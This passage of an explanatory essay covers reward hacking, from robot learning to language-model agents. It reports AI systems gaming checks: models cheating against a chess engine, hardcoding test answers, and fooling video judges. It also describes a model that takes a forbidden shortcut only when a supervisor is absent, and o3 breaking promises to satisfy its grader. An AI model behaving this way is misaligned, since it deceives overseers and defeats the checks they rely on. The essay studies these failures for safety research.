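$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clone}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(o,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi(a \mid o)\big],$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of recordings, $o$ is what the robot sensed and $a$ is the command the person gave. The formula contains no reward, so there is none to exploit. A cloned policy may still drop a brick or get lost in a situation that no demonstration covered, but these are ordinary failures.

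Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Demonstrations to Rewards* that the quality and quantity of demonstrations limit a policy trained on them. Engineers can improve the policy further with reinforcement learning, but any flaw in the reward can then affect what it learns. The demonstrations still help at this stage because a policy that sometimes succeeds can learn from a plain reward for success, without the partial rewards that taught Popov's arm to hold on to its brick.

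A common safeguard penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point $\pi_0$:

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0), \qquad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_0}\right].$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero if the two policies are identical. It grows when the new policy often does things that the starting policy rarely did. The designer chooses the weight $\beta$.

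Suppose, for simplicity, that the policy picks a whole behaviour at once. The policy that maximises $J_\beta$ then multiplies each behaviour's starting probability by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. For an exploit that earns $\Delta$ more reward than the intended behaviour, this gives

$$\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi(\text{intended})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{exploit})}{\pi_0(\text{intended})}\; e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

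If the exploit starts out a millionth as likely as the intended behaviour and earns 1 point more, a weight of 0.1 keeps it at about 2 per cent of the intended behaviour's probability. With a weight of 0.05, the exploit becomes 485 times as likely as the intended behaviour. The two are equally likely at a weight of about 0.07, but a designer who doesn't know that the exploit exists can't calculate this number.

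This formula does not favour an exploit that earns no extra reward. Many robot tasks pay 1 for success and 0 for failure, so an exploit can add little reward if the policy already succeeds nearly every time. If the policy succeeds 60 per cent of the time, a trick that always fools the success check has an advantage of 0.4. Demonstrations therefore protect best against exploits when the policy is already good, and less well on the hard tasks for which engineers most want reinforcement learning. The penalty also holds back better ways of doing the task as much as it holds back exploits.

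PPO's limit on each update is no substitute for this penalty. *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes VLAs with PPO and gives the limit as

$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \text{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big),$$

where $A$ is how much better a command turned out than expected, and $\rho$ is its new probability divided by its old one. With the common setting $\varepsilon = 0.2$, an update gains nothing by making a good command more than 1.2 times as probable. But the limit starts afresh from each new policy, and 1.2 multiplied by itself 76 times is about a million. A command with a starting probability of one in a million could therefore become the usual choice in under a hundred updates, if training kept sampling it.

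Whether training samples an exploit at all may matter more than either limit. A run as long as Rudin's, with about 147 million commands, would sample a one-in-a-million command about 147 times, but an exploit that needed ten such commands in a row would have a chance of $10^{-60}$ per attempt. Vibration should therefore be less common in policies that start from smooth human movement. But training could still reach it in stages if a slight tremor earned slightly more reward than no tremor.

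### Robot models after reinforcement learning

Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robotics to follow the pattern of language models, with large-scale imitation first and then reinforcement learning in simulation. If so, simulator errors will still matter for policies that start from demonstrations, because the last stage of their training will take place in a simulator. Some methods listed in *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) train vision-language-action models (VLAs) with rewards from another neural network that estimates progress on the task.

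Reinforcement learning has already led a VLA to a method that its demonstrations never showed. In every demonstration, the arm grasped an object, carried it to a target and put it down. After training on a reward given only at the end of each episode, the policy had learned to push the object to the target instead. The researchers named this "pushcut" and presented it as a discovery, which is fair if the object only has to reach the target. If the object were a full bowl of soup, pushing could be a degenerate solution, because the policy would get the same reward even if the soup spilled, unless the reward included a term for spilling.

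A VLA can also serve as a temporary teacher. *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents* (2026) tests this on tasks with deliberately simple rewards, where PPO alone often failed to learn anything useful in the time allowed. With occasional suggestions from a VLA, the policies learned faster and succeeded more often. Many kept improving after the suggestions stopped, which indicates that the VLA's own ability did not limit them. However, the VLA also no longer constrained how they moved. The evaluation measures only success rates and learning speed, which would not reveal whether a robot succeeded in an unwanted way.

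### Judges that watch video

When a robot is trained on real or realistic camera images, there is often no program that can compute whether it succeeded. Engineers increasingly use a vision-language model to judge success from the video. Christiano's hovering hand had already fooled human judges, and these models can be fooled in similar ways.

Gumbsch and colleagues trained a simulated arm to fit a nut onto a peg, using only a vision-language model's judgments as the reward. The model often classified the task as successful too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut. Over five training runs the reward rose, but the arm never completed the task. This is reward hacking, and it did not depend on any error in the simulated physics.

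The repair was to improve the judge's instructions before training. A second model rewrote the instructions, tested each version on clips from a few demonstrations, and kept any version with a higher score of

$$\text{TNR} + 0.01\,\text{TPR}.$$

TNR is the share of unfinished clips that the judge correctly rejects, and TPR is the share of finished clips that it correctly accepts. Giving TNR more weight is sensible because policies exploit false successes. But the score also has a degenerate solution. Instructions that make the judge reject every clip score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, while a judge that accepts every finished clip and only 2 per cent of unfinished ones scores 0.99. The search rarely recovered after finding the reject-everything solution, so the team ran it several times from different starting points and kept the best result.

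Policies learned better from the judge with the improved instructions than from other judges of this kind, and a real arm learned to put a lid on a pot. In these main experiments, the arm also learned directly from demonstrations, so both the demonstrations and the more accurate judge guided it toward the intended behavior.

In *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied networks that generate video of a robot doing a task. These networks can act as learned simulators or help robots plan. The team trained video generators by reinforcement learning with two existing reward models, VideoAlign and UnifiedReward-Flex, and identified four kinds of failure that these models had scored too highly.

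| What was wrong with the video | What the judge scored | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blur, shadow or an obstruction hid physical faults | visual quality | 0.79 out of 1 |
| The robot stayed still or made only trivial movements | match with the instruction | 2.76 out of 5 |
| The background had lost its detail, which left less to get wrong | visual quality | 0.80 out of 1 |
| The movement broke physical laws | physics | 3.0 out of 5 |

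The motionless robot resembles the humanoid that stands still to avoid falling, except that here staying still keeps the generator from drawing a difficult movement badly. Two of the scores are middling, and a high mark for visual quality doesn't measure whether the robot did its task. Li and colleagues define reward hacking as behaviour that scores higher than the intended behaviour while doing the task much worse, so identifying it would require comparing each score with that of a successful video. They also report that rewards mostly fluctuated within a narrow range during training. The cases are good evidence that these judges overlook failures, but only weak evidence that the generator learned to exploit those oversights during training.

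Their own judge first describes what happens in the video without seeing the instruction, so that the instruction can't influence the description. It then grades the task ($T$), the physics ($P$) and the picture ($V$), and combines the grades:

$$R = (0.7\,T + 0.2\,P + 0.1\,V)(0.5 + 0.5\,P).$$

Under this formula alone, a clear and physically plausible video of a robot that achieves nothing would score 0.30, while a video of a partly completed task with major physical faults ($T=0.45$, $P=0.25$, $V=1$) would score 0.29. Doing nothing would again score higher than a clumsy attempt, so a further rule sets the reward to zero whenever the evidence shows that the task failed. Li and colleagues went through 16 versions of this judge while testing on the same 180 clips, and they acknowledge that these results don't establish how well it works on new ones.

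A grader can also check too little. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model received a high reward for correctly answering a question about a chart, even though it had made up the visual evidence for its answer.

### Agents that act through text

Language-model agents write code, run programs and use websites instead of moving limbs. Their rewards come from software tests, answer checkers and other models, and the exploitable flaws are now in these. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists typical cases, such as writing the expected test answers into a program, training on the test set and playing down problems. GenProg similarly passed its sorting tests with an empty list. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) cites the developers' own reports on recent frontier models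 as showing reward hacking.

In a 2025 experiment, Palisade Research told language models to beat a chess engine but did not state the rules of chess. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) cites the experiment as a case of specification gaming by two reasoning models, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1. These models often cheated by default, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet cheated only when the researchers told them that normal play would not work. Nobody had trained the models on this task, so the cheating came from tendencies they already had rather than from a search that found a degenerate solution to it.

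Dharna and colleagues argue that models pretrained on internet-scale data have not removed the old failures and can "supercharge" them. Their examples of surprising behavior in machine learning include language models that manipulated a labelling system to make their performance look better, and a video-game agent that sought out in-game drugs because the resulting hallucinations made it appear to have succeeded. Like the robot stories, these cases show that such failures can happen but don't establish how common they are.

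Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, ran a more controlled test. They turned a set of small grid puzzles, designed in 2017 to study AI safety, into text. In each puzzle, the agent receives an observed reward, which is the proxy. Some puzzles also have a separate hidden reward, the true reward, which measures what the designer wants. The prompts included the grid and the available moves but not the goal.

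In one puzzle, a short path crosses a tile that deducts points from the observed reward only while a supervisor is present. The hidden reward deducts them either way. The team trained four sizes of the language model Qwen2.5, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning on the observed reward. Before training, all four did badly on both rewards. By the end of its run, the largest had an observed reward of about 40, close to the maximum, and a hidden reward of about 25. It had learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. This degenerate solution appeared even though training included a penalty on distance from the starting model, with a weight of 0.01.

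Two of the other results are better described as poor local optima. In a boat-race puzzle, the trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow tile and collected about 22 points of observed reward, while their hidden reward stayed near zero. Completing laps would have earned about 50 points of observed reward, so the observed reward favoured the intended behaviour, but training did not find it. In another puzzle, the smaller models walked into water, which ended the episode and stopped the loss of 1 point per step, although reaching the goal would have scored far more.

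Çağatan and Zhao attribute these failures to the models' initial competence. A model that can read the grid heads straight for the nearest reward, so it never tries anything else. The training algorithm compares attempts in groups of four, so if one attempt in a thousand completed a lap, 99.6 per cent of groups would contain no lap to learn from. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed the shortcut but did not prevent it. A good starting policy can therefore narrow the search around the wrong behaviour as well as the right one. Starting from demonstrations protects a robot against this because the demonstrations show the intended task.

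### From robots to more capable AI

Writers on AI safety often cite the robot examples as a warning about more capable systems. They argue that search found the flaws in the robots' rewards and simulators because it selected for a score, and that this didn't depend on legs or motors. Developers also train more capable AI by selecting for scores, so these writers expect it to find flaws too, probably subtler ones.

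The robot cases support a modest version of the starting point. They prove that a search can find such flaws without understanding the task, but they don't show how often this happens. The next step, that motors were not essential, also holds up well because the parked cars and the radio circuits had no joints, but it does not hold for every case. A vibrating foot depends on errors in simulated contact, and a language model that writes software involves no contact forces. Only the robot evidence about flawed rewards carries over, along with the general lesson that whatever computes the score can have bugs.

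The claim about training is truer now than when most of the robot stories appeared. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), developers train large language models by reinforcement learning in about a million environments, and this stage uses more computing overall than pretraining. Someone has to write a grader for each environment, and some of these graders very likely contain mistakes.

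The least certain prediction is that more capable systems will find subtler flaws. Pan's larger networks found loopholes that smaller ones missed, but only under some flawed rewards. In the supervisor puzzle, the 14-billion-parameter model also earned a higher hidden reward than the smaller models, though a gap remained. Greater ability can improve both performance on the intended task and exploitation of the loophole.

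### A policy with no idea of its grader

One objection is that the robots are the wrong kind of example, because people who worry about advanced AI are often thinking of a system that works out how its developers score it and acts on that. The policy that Chen's team trained for the A1 receives 48 numbers about the robot's body and the requested motion, none of which describes the program that computes the reward. Such a policy can't pursue reward as a goal, and it cheats only in a figurative sense.

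The objection is right that robot cases are no evidence that AI systems come to care about their scores. But they do show that a system can exploit a flaw in its score without caring about the score. Whether language models come to care about their scores has to be tested on language models.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A reward-seeker and a model that follows its developers' wishes behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers want. To tell them apart, the team trained two copies of the same model on different sets of made-up documents. In one set, the grader rewarded completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were swapped.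 They put this information in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might recognise a prompt as a test.

The team then gave both copies a coding task they could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. It repeated this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
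|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A comparison on 14 coding evaluations makes it unlikely that the later model was simply more suggestible. When the documents described a conflict between the grader's coding style preferences and someone else's, later versions sided with the grader more. When the documents described a disagreement between two other parties, such as users and developers, behaviour changed comparatively little over training. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, training that deliberately taught reward hacking raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

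The experiment measures what happens after researchers implant a false belief, and the strength of the trend varied between tasks. The result also may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reported an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, but the effect did not appear. This was a single project done during a training course, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks is not enough by itself to produce the effect.

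### One simulator or a million environments

Varied training may be part of the explanation. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at several organisations, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. Variety could be one such pressure, because it can favour strategies that work across environments over tricks that work in only one.

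Suppose a training run consists of a million attempts, and a policy needs 10,000 attempts to learn a trick. If all the attempts take place in one simulator, the policy can easily learn a trick that works only there, such as a vibration that suits one contact model. If the attempts are spread evenly over 1,000 environments, the policy has only 1,000 in which to learn each local trick, which is too few. It still has the full million to learn a strategy that works in every environment. Working out what the grader checks for could be such a strategy, but a robot policy trained in one simulator has little to gain from anything so general.

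An earlier toy model, *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward*, makes the competition explicit. In each environment $i$, the expected reward is

$$R_i = p_i\,s_i + (1-p_i)\,\ell_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model reasons about its reward, $s_i$ is what it earns when it does, and $\ell_i$ is what it earns from local skill when it doesn't. If improvements in $s$ and $p$ carry over between environments and improvements in $\ell$ don't, adding environments speeds up reward-seeking but not local skill. Beyond a critical number of environments, reward-seeking wins. That number is higher if the model rarely reasons about reward to begin with.

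The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward helps from the start and transfers well. Reward-seeking can also win in a single environment if its advantage is large enough, so varied environments aren't strictly necessary. A reader of the post objected that transfer doesn't distinguish reward-seeking from useful general skills, since arithmetic also works in many environments. The objection seems correct, so varied training should favour competence as well as reward-seeking. The balance between them would depend on how often the graders reward something other than good work.

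### Knowing what people meant

Another objection is that pretrained models understand instructions. Sims's creatures had no concept of walking, but a language model can explain why falling over doesn't count as walking. It could also supply many of the rules that designers never think to write down, such as which coils a fusion reactor's controller should leave alone.

Without further training, Qwen3-235B-Instruct had a hidden reward of −9 in the boat-race puzzle. When Çağatan and Zhao told it to complete laps, its reward rose to 22. A related model that reasons at length before acting scored 48, close to the maximum, without being told the goal. Part of what looks like gaming in these puzzles was therefore confusion about the task, and a clear instruction or a better model removed much of it.

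But a model can know what people want and still do something else. The late version of o3 sometimes acknowledged in its written reasoning that its developers preferred honesty, then broke the promise anyway. Training changes behaviour according to the score, so knowing the intended task helps prevent degenerate solutions only to the extent that the model already acts on that knowledge or the grader rewards it for doing so.

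How often it acts on that knowledge at the start can make a large difference. Let $p$ be the probability that a model exploits a flaw and $\Delta$ the extra reward for doing so. If training follows the slope of the expected reward, the log-odds $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ change at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{dz}{dt} \propto p\,(1-p)\,\Delta.$$

At $p = 0.5$ the rate is $0.25\,\Delta$, and at $p = 0.001$ it is about 250 times smaller. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from the research group Geodesic, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer". The strongest argument for pretraining as a safeguard is that if a model almost never cheats, training has little cheating to reinforce. But as long as $\Delta$ is positive, the rate is never zero, and a long enough run can still make cheating common.

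How reward hacking develops also depends on the details of the training run. In coding experiments, *SimHack* (2026) found that the same starting model developed reward hacking in very different ways under different training recipes. Even in repeated runs of the same recipe, the hacking began at different times, although the model started each run with the same knowledge of what programmers want.
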